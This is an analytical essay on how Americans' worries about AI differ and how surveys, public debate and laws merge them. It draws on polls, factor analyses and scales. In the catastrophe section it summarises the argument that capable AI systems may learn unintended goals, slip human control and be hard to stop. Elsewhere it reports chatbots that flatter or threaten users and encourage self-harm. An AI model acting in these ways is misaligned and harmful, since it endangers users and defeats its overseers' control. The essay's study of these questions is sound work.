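# Public worries about AI: how they differ, and what treating them as one does to policy

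## What are the worries, and what does it mean to conflate them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people long thought needed a human mind, such as writing, translating or holding a conversation. For *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults in June 2026 how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by the following summer and has hardly changed since.

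The figure doesn't show what the 52% are concerned about. One person may expect to lose their job, another may have had bad advice from a chatbot, and another may think that AI could kill everyone. Conflating these worries means treating them as one, whether in a survey question, a public argument or a law. The damage this does depends on how much the worries differ in their assumptions about AI and in who could do anything about them.

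### Four worries

Power-and-jobs worries are fears that AI will remove or degrade work and concentrate wealth and control in a few hands. In 2023 the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days, partly over the use of digital replicas of performers. A replica threatens an actor's living only if it is good, and people with this worry usually assume that AI works, perhaps too well, and that the gains go to whoever owns it. Making the system more accurate makes the threat worse, so legislatures, employers, unions and competition authorities would have to act, rather than engineers. Computer Weekly reported that Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan, warned at the 2026 World Economic Forum of "civil unrest" unless governments and companies work together to soften the effect on jobs.

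Reliability worries are fears that AI will fail by being wrong, biased or misleading where people depend on it. For example, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that a bereavement discount could be claimed after the trip. The airline refused to pay, and in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held it responsible for what the chatbot had said. Developers can reduce such errors, businesses can check the AI they put in front of customers, and courts and regulators can decide who pays when it goes wrong.

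Conversation worries concern what chatbots say and do in dialogue, such as flattering or threatening users, feigning love, feeding delusions or encouraging self-harm. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company Character.AI in 2024 after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. He had become attached to one of its companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. People with this worry assume that AI affects its users in ways nobody intended. A companion chatbot can get every fact right, keep its user talking as its designers hoped, and still leave the user worse off. The companies that design the product would have to change it, or child-protection authorities would have to make them. The law gives those authorities little help. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, cite research showing that current laws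 do not define psychological harm, which makes it hard to settle which risks cause it.

Catastrophe worries are fears that AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some involve people using AI to build weapons. The more distinctive ones assume that AI escapes control, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) set out the usual argument for them in *What Is AI Safety?*. As AI systems become more capable, they become better at pursuing long-term goals without supervision. Those goals may conflict with human flourishing, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and because developers already find that systems learn goals other than the ones they meant to teach. A capable enough system with such goals would be hard to stop.

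Some of the people who build AI hold this worry. On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, saying that it and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Only a few companies, and the governments able to inspect or stop them, could do much about such a risk. The evidence also differs, because there is no past extinction to study. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) therefore bases its assessment of catastrophic risks mainly on tests of what models can do and on expert judgement.

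The four worries do not cover everything. Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, found that 57% of adults rated the risks of AI for society as high. When Pew asked these people to give their main reason in their own words, the most common answer, at 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy. This overlaps with the worries about work and conversation but doesn't fit fully under either. Another 18% mentioned damage to accurate information, and 11% mentioned crime and other malicious use. The 17% who gave reasons to do with control are hard to classify. One of them, a man in his sixties quoted by Pew, wrote that society would be too slow to regulate AI. That is a complaint about legislators, and someone could make it without believing that a machine will ever resist being switched off.

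### Where conflation happens

Surveys conflate worries about AI when their questions are too general to separate them. Pew's question about concern and excitement is one example. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences on regulation, has two more. Respondents rated on seven-point scales whether AI is "an opportunity or a risk to human society" and whether it requires regulation. Someone who wants airlines held responsible for their chatbots and someone who wants to halt AI research can both choose the top of each scale.

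Such questions are useful because a pollster who repeats the same words for years can detect a change of mood. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of good tracking studies among the main gaps in the field. But the general question can miss a change in what people have in mind. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of Americans who told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71%, while the share who were more concerned than excited went from 51% to 52%. Expecting fewer jobs is not quite the same as worrying about them, but anyone who followed only the general question would have missed this shift.

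*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes researchers moving from single approval questions to measures that separate concerns about bias, secrecy, misinformation and the displacement of human decisions. But the dominant method is still to take one attitude score and look for what predicts it.

In public argument, people usually conflate worries about AI by grouping them under one label. *A normie's guide to understanding the global AI safety debate* (Jaipragas, 2026), a column for Singapore's Straits Times, describes a growing "catalogue of doomsday scenarios" that runs from mass unemployment through home-made cyberattacks and bioweapons to human extinction. This is a fair description of the debate, but problems arise when people carry their belief or disbelief in one scenario over to the others. A reader who finds extinction far-fetched may dismiss unemployment too, and a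 campaigner may quote polling about jobs as though it showed support for a halt to AI research.

A single law or executive order can combine several aims. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 instructed federal agencies on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, points out that it covered civil rights, disruption to work and defence against biological threats. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", meaning an idea loose enough for different groups to cooperate on without agreeing what it means. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was much narrower and dealt mainly with AI that could cause mass casualties or very large financial damage. Wang compares it with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which stressed discrimination and independent audits. A model could meet either document's standard and fail the other's.

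Suppose three voters all tell Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI. The first, a translator whose agency now pays only for correcting machine drafts, wants protection for workers. The second lost money because of a chatbot's mistake and wants the company to be liable. The third, whose twelve-year-old talks to a companion chatbot every night, wants limits on what such products may do with children. Their legislator sees that 52% of respondents gave the same answer, decides that the public wants action on AI, and passes a law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The law requires developers to test whether each model could help someone build a weapon or could evade human control.

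The law may be a good one, but it addresses none of the three voters' worries. A model that passes the tests still translates as cheaply as before, so the translator is no better off. The law doesn't help the customer either, because the tests don't look for wrong fares. The child's chatbot may run on a model too small or too old for the law to cover, and even if it runs on a frontier model, a test for weapons knowledge will not detect flattery. All three voters might support the law if asked, and still have good reason to tell Pew the following year that they were more concerned than excited. A fourth voter, who fears extinction, would be in the same position after a law on children's chatbots.

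### Overlap without conflation

People conflate worries about AI when they take evidence for one as evidence for another, or count a remedy for one as a remedy for the rest. Worries can overlap without being conflated. A hiring program that marks down women is biased, which makes it a reliability worry, and it also keeps women from getting jobs. Franzen is less afraid of AI killing everyone than of "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans", a fear that falls somewhere between the worries about concentrated power and catastrophe. One remedy can also address two worries.

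*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has signatories with very different concerns. They include SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers, the campaign group Pause AI, and Megan Garcia, who signed as an individual. The preamble describes one problem, a "race to replace" human beings, but the demands that follow address several. One is to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Another opposes AI monopolies, and a third would have companies test chatbots for increased suicidal thinking before release, as drug makers test drugs. Developers would be liable for defects, which would help both the customer and the parent in the example above. The declaration offers the translator less. It says that prosperity should be shared and that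 large changes to work need democratic support, but it includes no specific protection.

In a poll of 1,004 likely voters that accompanies the text, 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI, 72% thought AI companies should be legally responsible for harms, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The percentages don't show whether the same people gave all three answers, or which demand those people would put first, even though they are close enough to look like one public mood.

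### How "AI safety" became an umbrella term

People most often group all these worries under the label "AI safety". According to *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), published by the news site Semafor, for most of the preceding decade a small group of people used the term for catastrophic and largely theoretical risks, while researchers on algorithmic bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields. Then ChatGPT and similar products made AI a widespread public concern. By March 2024, the new US AI Safety Institute had a mandate that ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, and the term even covered which ethnicities an image generator should depict.

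Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned of extinction for many years, told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different problems and need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group long focused on existential risk, wanted people to be more precise: "If you’re talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." Albergotti agreed, arguing that nobody would ask the US agency that protects workers from physical harm to also prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. This is a good argument against giving every problem to one agency, but a weaker one against using a broad term, since several agencies can work under the same term. Albergotti also worried that a wide definition would draw safety into the political quarrel over "woke AI".

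Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputed this history. In Nelson's view, the term had always been broad, and the British government narrowed it in 2023 when it set up an institute to study technical problems with future advanced systems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) also describes a recent narrowing, towards existential risk and away from decades of engineering work on robust and reliable systems. Fearnley and Habli start from safety engineering as well, where safety meant freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Systemic injustice, human extinction and milder harms to mental wellbeing were all added to that definition later. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they follow different groups who used the same word. Albergotti is probably right about the circle around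 Yudkowsky, but wrong if the claim is that nobody else had used the term before.

The dispute over the word is partly about which risks get attention. Yudkowsky suspected that people who work on bias were broadening the term to stop efforts to prevent extinction. People on the other side argue that talk of catastrophe reduces concern for harms already happening, a claim called the distraction hypothesis. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary*, treat the idea of two hostile camps as a caricature.

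Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the fullest case for the wide meaning. They define AI safety research as research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, and they count nothing else. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, yet in practice treat work on bias, privacy or concentrated power as marginal. The boundary matters because it affects who gets funding and whom politicians consult, and a broad one would let people judge each effort on its merits. Fearnley and Habli also see benefits, including a fuller view of how risks interact, but warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word stops guiding anybody's work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition seems sound for a field of research, but it is less useful to legislators, who have to know which harm a particular clause is meant to prevent.

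Both meanings of "AI safety" were in use in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has separate headings for reliability, loss of control, labour markets and human autonomy, so its contents page makes clear that the title is meant broadly. The Future of Life Institute now campaigns for the Declaration, and Aguirre's statement for it lists harm to children, lost jobs and concentrated power separately. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), by contrast, used "AI safety advocates" to mean groups such as ControlAI, which sponsors online videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

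Members of the public may have neither meaning in mind. *Public Perceptions of AI* (Civiqs, 2025) found that Americans who thought AI unsafe mainly cited inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation. In a study that Save the Children publicised ahead of a UN summit, children wanted AI companies to make AI safe, and their biggest concern, at 68%, was that algorithms spread fake information.

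## Do people hold separate worries or one general unease?

Worries about AI can be logically distinct without people holding them separately. Someone who is uneasy about AI in general might report high concern on every poll question, while someone else might fear for their job and find talk of extinction silly. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by looking at which survey answers rise and fall together, usually with factor analysis, but the same data can support both the view that the public has one general unease and the view that it has separate worries.

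### How factor analysis works

Suppose a survey asks people how much they worry about six possible effects of AI, grouped into three pairs. The jobs and power pair covers AI costing people their work and making a few companies too powerful. The reliability pair covers AI giving wrong medical advice and treating some groups unfairly. The conversation pair covers chatbots feeding delusions and making lonely people dependent. The researcher calculates the correlation between the answers to every two questions, which is 1 if they move together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Say it is 0.7 within each pair and 0.3 between questions from different pairs.

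The researcher now looks for a few underlying scores that could account for this pattern. The simplest method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the six answers that captures the most variation between people, then the sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. Each weighted sum is called a component, and its eigenvalue is the amount of variation it captures. Each question contributes one unit of variation, so the six eigenvalues add up to 6. Factor analysis uses similar reasoning but also sets aside the part of each answer that is specific to that question.

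In this example, the component that captures the most variance is the plain sum of all six answers. Its eigenvalue is the sum of any one question's correlations with all six: 1 with itself, 0.7 with its partner and 0.3 with each of the other four. The remaining components are contrasts, in which some answers count positively and others negatively.

| Component | Calculation | Eigenvalue | Share of variation |
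|---|---|---|---|
| All six answers added together | 1 + 0.7 + (4 × 0.3) | 2.9 | 48% |
| One pair against another (two components) | 1 + 0.7 − (2 × 0.3) | 1.1 each | 18% each |
| One question against its partner (three components) | 1 − 0.7 | 0.3 each | 5% each |

A researcher who stops at the top row will report one general unease, which explains 48% of the variation, far more than any other component. Another may follow a common rule of thumb and keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, since each captures more variation than a single question would. This leaves three components, which the researcher reports as three worries. Both researchers are right, because respondents who worry about one thing tend to worry about the rest, but they also differ in which pair worries them most. The three-worry result is more fragile because an eigenvalue of 1.1 is barely above the cutoff. A stricter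 rule, which compares the eigenvalues with those from random numbers, could reject that result in a small sample.

Another common statistic, Cronbach's alpha, is even less helpful. It measures how closely the answers to a set of questions are related, and it depends on the number of questions and their average correlation. In the example the average correlation is 0.38, so alpha is (6 × 0.38) ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.38), or 0.79. Researchers commonly accept anything above 0.7, so they could combine the six answers into one "worry about AI" score, even though the example was built to contain three separate worries.

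### What the published scales find

Many researchers combine different worries into one measure. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, asked respondents to rate eight concerns about AI, including a threat to their own job, from 1 to 7. It combined the answers into a single concern scale with an alpha of 0.87. That implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between answers, which would fit either one worry or several.

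A scale can have a high alpha even when it measures several separate worries, as a German survey shows. In *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025) gave 21 statements to 3,270 adults in January 2025. Alpha for the whole scale was 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. Yet their confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a grouping that researchers fix in advance, supported four separate factors: fear of having to learn to use AI, fear of being replaced at work, fear that AI will sideline or escape people, and fear of humanlike machines.

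The factors don't match the four worries well. Three of the six statements in the job-replacement group are about becoming dependent on AI, growing lazier and losing the ability to reason. Another statement, elsewhere in the scale, is that AI could get out of control and malfunction. People who expect a faulty product and people who expect a machine uprising would both agree with it, and no statistical method can separate two worries measured by the same question.

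For *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (2025), Uğur and Dursun surveyed 1,151 adults in 2024 through mailing lists, social media and printed forms, and found nine factors. These included job-replacement anxiety, discomfort at interacting with AI directly, and "cybernetic revolt", the fear that AI will dominate humans. Each question's loading on its factor, which is roughly the correlation between the two, was between 0.51 and 0.84. Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.15 to 0.61, so the factors were related but distinguishable.

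There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Uğur and Dursun took their 63 questions from existing scales. Each scale was designed to measure one thing with similarly worded questions, which makes separate factors likely. Two of the nine factors, confidence with technology and willingness to learn about AI, aren't worries. The 190 degrees of freedom they report for a preliminary test would fit a set of 20 questions, not 63. Discomfort at talking to a machine also differs from fear of what a chatbot might do to a lonely teenager.

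*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) instead divides worries about AI by the function the system performs, with one part for each of four functions. A sample of 891 people answered it about AI in lending, recruitment and medical treatment. Their answers can show whether people fear AI more in one use than another, but not whether they fear error or unemployment.

Olpak (2026), in *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, reviewed 51 studies of scales that measure attitudes to AI. In 22 of the studies the scale had two dimensions, in nine it had one, and in eight it had three. The two dimensions are typically favourable and unfavourable attitudes, and the unfavourable one combines worries about privacy, lost jobs, ethical problems and loss of human control. The three-dimensional scales mostly divide attitudes in other ways, such as into beliefs, feelings and intentions.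 A workplace scale with six dimensions separates job insecurity from the perceived quality of AI. But none of these scales tests whether worries divide into power and jobs, reliability, and conversation.

The evidence is better that people see catastrophe as a separate risk. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that existential and immediate risks load on different factors. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) suggests one reason. American voters and AI experts rated 18 scenarios separately for likelihood and damage. Both groups thought existential scenarios, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much more damaging. The answers about damage formed four clusters. A question about "concern" lets respondents combine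 likelihood and damage however they like, so someone who thinks extinction is a remote possibility may give the same answer as someone who thinks biased hiring is certain.

### Types of people or amounts of worry

Latent class analysis groups people by their answers, whereas factor analysis groups the questions. It assumes that the public consists of a few hidden types, each with a typical set of answers, and estimates how many types there are and how common each is. If separate worries divided the public, we would expect to find one type that worries about jobs but not accuracy, and another that worries about accuracy but not jobs.

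*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* applied this method to 5,255 Americans whom Pew had surveyed in August 2024. The analysis used six specific concerns (bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccuracy, weaker human connection and job loss) and three general questions about mood, trust and regulation. It produced four groups:

| Group | Share of adults | Typical answer on the six concerns |
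|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Scattered, with about half the answers "not too" or "not at all" concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" |

On the six concerns, the groups look very much like points on one line from low to high concern, although the paper presents them as qualitatively different. No group was worried about job loss but unconcerned about inaccuracy. Members of the Extreme Alarm group had a 94% probability of choosing "extremely concerned" about impersonation and a 74% probability for job loss, the lowest of their six.

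The paper's argument is stronger on trust. The Moderate Skeptics doubted that AI could drive better than people more than any other group did, including the far more worried Extreme Alarm group. So people can be more worried about AI without being more doubtful of its competence, but this doesn't amount to separate worries about different harms.

The study could have missed a smaller group with one intense worry. The statistical fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most the researchers tried. They rejected a five-group version because its smallest group held 1.5% of the sample, below the 5% minimum they had set. The six concerns also don't include extinction or harmful chatbots, so the analysis couldn't have found people who fear only those.

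Some of the general unease may have little to do with AI. Members of the Extreme Alarm group also saw speeding, drunk driving and danger to cyclists as worse local problems than the other groups did. In Germany, Hajek and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.34 between AI anxiety and symptoms of general anxiety. That leaves nearly nine tenths of the variation in AI anxiety unexplained, but some people evidently worry more than others about most things. Some may also prefer the end of a scale. If one respondent ticks "extremely" all the way down a list and another ticks "somewhat", answers to different items will correlate whatever the list is about.

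### Sixteen concerns compared

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey with a much longer list, run by the website Clearer Thinking. In it, 403 Americans recruited online in October 2025 rated 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Three quarters of them had an average rating above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), and the median was 2.63. Every concern correlated positively with every other, at 0.48 on average, and a single factor accounted for about 50% of the variation. Travis M. takes both the correlations and the factor as evidence of an overall level of concern.

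The average correlation of 0.48 and the leading component's 51% share of the variance are closer to one piece of evidence than two, because with 16 questions the first figure by itself implies roughly the second. They also don't rule out separate worries. If the 16 concerns formed four groups of four, with correlations of 0.72 within groups and 0.42 between them, the average would still be 0.48 and the leading component would still explain about 51% of the variance, but three more components would have eigenvalues of about 1.5. A researcher would have to look at how the correlations cluster to tell this case from a single unease.

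The ranking says more about which worries matter most. Travis M. ranked the concerns individually. Sorted by the definitions that participants read, they line up with the four worries roughly as follows:

| Nearest worry | Concerns, with rank out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Power and jobs | Authoritarian control (3), job losses (4), concentration of power (5), plagiarism of human work (9), inequality (11) |
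| Reliability | Ideological bias (8), discrimination (10), low-quality content (14) |
| Conversation | Relationships with AI (15) |
| Catastrophe | Autonomous weapons (6), handing ever more control to AI (7), superintelligence (13) |
| None of the four | Misinformation (1), scams and manipulation (2), people using AI secretly (12), suffering of AI systems (16) |

The two greatest concerns were about people using AI to deceive other people. The definition of misinformation described deepfakes and swarms of bots pretending to be human, so the worry is about AI that works as its user intends, not AI that is unreliable. Authoritarian control came third, and the top three were clearly ahead of everything from fifth place down. The order in the middle of the list is much less certain because neighbouring concerns had overlapping margins of error. The suffering of AI systems was far below the rest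 and was the only concern with an average under 2.

Worries about catastrophe ranked apart, with autonomous weapons, which armies already use, in sixth place and superintelligence in thirteenth. AI relationships may have ranked low partly because the definition covered bonds between people and AI companions, not chatbots encouraging self-harm. The researchers left out children's access to inappropriate content, which they noticed becoming more prominent during the study.

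Some of these concerns drew different groups of people, which one general unease wouldn't predict. Conservatives worried somewhat less than progressives about inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and discrimination (−0.16), but not about the other 14 concerns. People who called themselves spiritual worried more about autonomous weapons, superintelligence and AI relationships (correlations of 0.20 to 0.25). These effects are small, but a politician who campaigned on AI and inequality would face a partisan divide that a campaign about scams would not.

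### How the question changes the answer

When people rate each worry separately, a majority expresses concern about nearly every one. In May 2026, Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) reported that 86% of 1,519 respondents were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation in what AI produces, 82% about job loss and 81% about bias. The margin of error was about three points, so these three worries are hard to rank.

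The share of people who count as worried depends heavily on which answers the pollster includes. For misinformation, the 86% consists of 33% who were extremely concerned, 26% who were very concerned and 28% who were somewhat concerned. Counting only the top two answers would give 58%, and counting only the top one would give a third. Verasight also found that about 50% agreed they felt anxious about the rise of AI, while 22% disagreed. So a good many people say they are concerned about misinformation without feeling anxious about AI. Dreksler and colleagues found that the great majority of survey questions about AI measure what people believe rather than what they feel or do.

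Forced-choice questions, which make people choose between worries, can show larger gaps between those worries than separate ratings do. In a group of 100 people, all might be concerned about lost jobs, false information and harmful chatbots, while 60 care most about jobs, 30 about false information and ten about chatbots. Separate ratings would give 100% for each worry, and a forced choice would give 60%, 30% and 10%. A campaigner could quote the ratings to argue that everyone is concerned about chatbots, and an opponent could quote the forced choice to argue that hardly anyone is. A legislator with time for only one bill needs the forced choice, but one who wants to know whether voters would object to a chatbot bill is better off with the ratings.

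Asking people to pick three worries from a list distorts the results in its own way. If the list has 16 worries, each is chosen by 19% of people on average, and no more than five can be chosen by a majority, however frightened people are. The format also makes it almost impossible to detect a general factor of unease, which can appear when people rate each worry. Because everyone makes the same number of picks, choosing one worry leaves less room for the others, so the correlations between them are slightly negative on average. Part of the disagreement about whether the public has one worry or several therefore comes from differences in how surveys ask the question.

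Open-ended questions separate worries in another way, because people mention only what comes to mind. When Pew asked people in 2025 why they rated AI's risks as high, only 18% mentioned damage to accurate information. Different years and samples explain part of the gap with Verasight's 86%, but most of it must arise because Pew's respondents had to volunteer a main reason, while Verasight's only had to agree with a suggestion.

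Even when people describe their worries in their own words, researchers can still merge them when sorting the answers. In *AI competence and sentiment*, the smallest of four themes, "concerns about the impact on human intelligence, ethics, and control", made up 13% of the coded passages. It includes remarks that AI makes people dull, can't be trusted, is a threat and still needs improvement. This puts someone who finds AI unreliable in the same category as someone who finds it menacing.

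The setting in which people are asked also affects the worries they report. For *2024 Assessment of Public Anxieties About AI* (2025), researchers in the United Kingdom first held focus groups, in which 86% of participants said they had no significant concerns. They then found deep anxieties about job security, privacy and governance in an anonymous survey of 867 people and in 53 interviews. The researchers suggest that people may have been embarrassed to admit fear in front of others. The later questions may also have prompted worries that participants hadn't thought about before.

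Answers also depend on who the question says is at risk. In the Clearer Thinking survey, 55% expressed high concern about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. Adding detail made much less difference. All participants read a sentence about each concern, and the half who also read a longer description with examples averaged only 0.14 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant. If people change their answers a lot when asked to compare worries but hardly at all when told more about them, pollsters should probably put more effort into the choices they offer than into the explanations.

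### How AI ranks against other issues

Even a forced choice between AI worries doesn't measure salience, meaning how much people care about AI compared with rent, crime or health care. Voters can be very concerned about something without thinking about it when they vote. In November 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argued that campaigners could raise AI's political salience by talking about everyday concerns such as employment, relationships and mental health, and that the public would then demand rules that also reduce larger risks. The argument assumes that AI was not yet as pressing to voters as campaigners wanted.

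Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that concern among young adults was still rising in June 2026, as was worry about lost jobs. But this doesn't show whether AI became a higher priority for them, because a 25-year-old can become more worried about AI and, in the same year, even more worried about rent. To find out whether AI still ranked low in autumn 2026, a pollster would have had to ask people to name the country's most important problems or to rank AI among them. Salience also has to be measured separately for each worry. Unemployment may decide someone's vote whether or not they blame AI for it, while hardly anyone who isn't already thinking about AI will name chatbot dependence as a national problem.

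### Whether the worries appear together in the media

People learn about most of these dangers from news and social media, so a general unease could come from coverage that presents them together. To check this, researchers could count how often the same article or thread mentions, say, both unemployment and extinction. They would also need to check whether the writer treats them as one problem, since an article can mention both but discuss them separately.

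Studies of news and social media are a small part of the research on public attitudes. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications from 2011 to early 2025. Nearly 60% used surveys, while about 11 (4.4%) analysed social media and about eight (3.2%) analysed news. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, was almost absent from the empirical studies. Many worries about catastrophe involve AI at or beyond that level, so research from this period provides little evidence on whether the media linked them to worries about jobs or accuracy.

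Biały and colleagues found that attitudes to AI vary with its use. People tend to accept it where it seems to help an expert, as in medical diagnosis, and to resist it where it replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties, as in surveillance. Someone with only a general unease would not draw these distinctions. A person who ticks "very concerned" for every risk on a list may well still welcome software that checks their scan for tumours.

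## What do people fear about jobs and power?

Most Americans expect AI to leave their country with fewer jobs, but their fears about jobs and power vary. People may be afraid of losing their own job, of mass unemployment, or of work that no longer gives them dignity. They may also fear that the gains will go to the rich, or that a few companies or governments will become too powerful. A plumber can feel safe from AI and still dread what mass unemployment would do to their customers. Pollsters have asked a lot about the number of jobs and much less about what the remaining jobs will be like.

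### Expecting fewer jobs

Between 2024 and June 2026, the share of Americans who told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose by seven points to 71%. The margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. Only 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected little difference and 14% weren't sure. The rise was largest among adults under 30:

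| Age | More concerned than excited, 2024 | More concerned than excited, 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

The share of all adults who were more concerned than excited hardly changed between these years because the age groups moved in different directions. Concern rose by 16 points among the youngest adults and fell by nine among people aged 50 to 64. Yet the older group became, if anything, slightly more likely to expect job losses, so optimism about employment can't explain why its concern fell.

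When Pew first asked about concern and excitement over AI in 2021, 37% of people were more concerned and 18% were more excited. The share who were more excited had halved by 2026. Among people over 30, nearly all the increase in concern came before the end of summer 2023. Among those under 30, concern kept rising, from 31% in 2021 to 42% in 2023 and 55% in 2026.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025. This is higher than the figure for losses within 20 years, even though the longer period includes the shorter one. The two organisations use different samples and wording, so the gap is probably weak evidence about when people think the losses will come.

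Both questions are about what people expect to happen, and someone who expects fewer jobs may not fear for their own, for example because they are about to retire. Jobs also aren't the first thing most people think of. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, a poll from June 2026, only 5% of voters mentioned threats to jobs when they described AI in their own words.

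### The Anthropic Public Record

The largest recent survey to ask Americans how worried they were about AI is the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026). The AI company paid the polling firm YouGov to survey 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. On some subjects, respondents had to pick three items from a list. For example, 48% included curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, out of 17 options. For fears, respondents flagged any of 20 possible harms that concerned them personally, then rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried".

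By this measure, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. No other harm worried a majority. The 64% can't be compared with the 48% who hoped for cures, because only the question about hopes limited people to three picks. The 64% is well below the 82% who told Verasight in May 2026 that they were at least somewhat concerned about job loss. The flagging step may partly explain this gap, because a person who would tick "somewhat concerned" on a scale might not flag the same item on a long list.

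Job loss was the most common worry in every state and in both main parties, at 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans. People with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more likely to worry about it than people who had not gone beyond high school. But only 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about it, compared with 70% of people who never used it. We can't tell from a single survey whether using AI reassures people by showing them its limits or whether people who already liked it were the first to take it up.

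Anthropic sells the kind of system that people fear will replace them, and it uses the survey's results to support its own policy proposals, so there is reason to be careful with them. Some of the results are unfavorable to AI companies, though. Only 15% of respondents trusted these companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The result on jobs is also close to that of an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). Anthropic's sponsorship probably affected the choice of questions more than the answers.

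### One's own job and everyone else's

None of these questions separates people who fear for their own jobs from people who fear for the economy. Even Anthropic's instruction to flag harms of personal concern doesn't separate them, because a retired teacher can be personally concerned about other people's jobs.

A British survey distinguishes worry about the economy from worry about one's own job. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports on 2,000 members of the public surveyed in April 2026. Among the 1,215 workers in that group, 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI, but 38% were worried that AI would replace their own job. In the United States, 41% of employed people were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* (2026), which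 describes a survey for the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

Both answers behind the British gap can be reasonable, though some of the gap may be wishful thinking. If AI removed one job in ten, nine workers in ten would be right to feel safe, but they could still suffer from the recession that followed, through lost customers, higher taxes or a grown-up child who can't find work. In the King's survey, 57% of the public thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates and lead to widespread unemployment. Half thought widespread job losses would do more damage than an ordinary recession, since AI would improve further and take more jobs before workers had recovered. And 22% expected jobs to disappear fast enough to cause civil unrest, rising to 34% among students.

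Fear for one's own job also varies more between groups. In Britain, 45% of graduate workers were worried about being replaced, compared with 34% of other workers. In the Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried, a much wider gap than the five points between the parties in Anthropic's survey. A politician's promise to save "your job" from AI may therefore appeal to a narrower group than a promise to save jobs.

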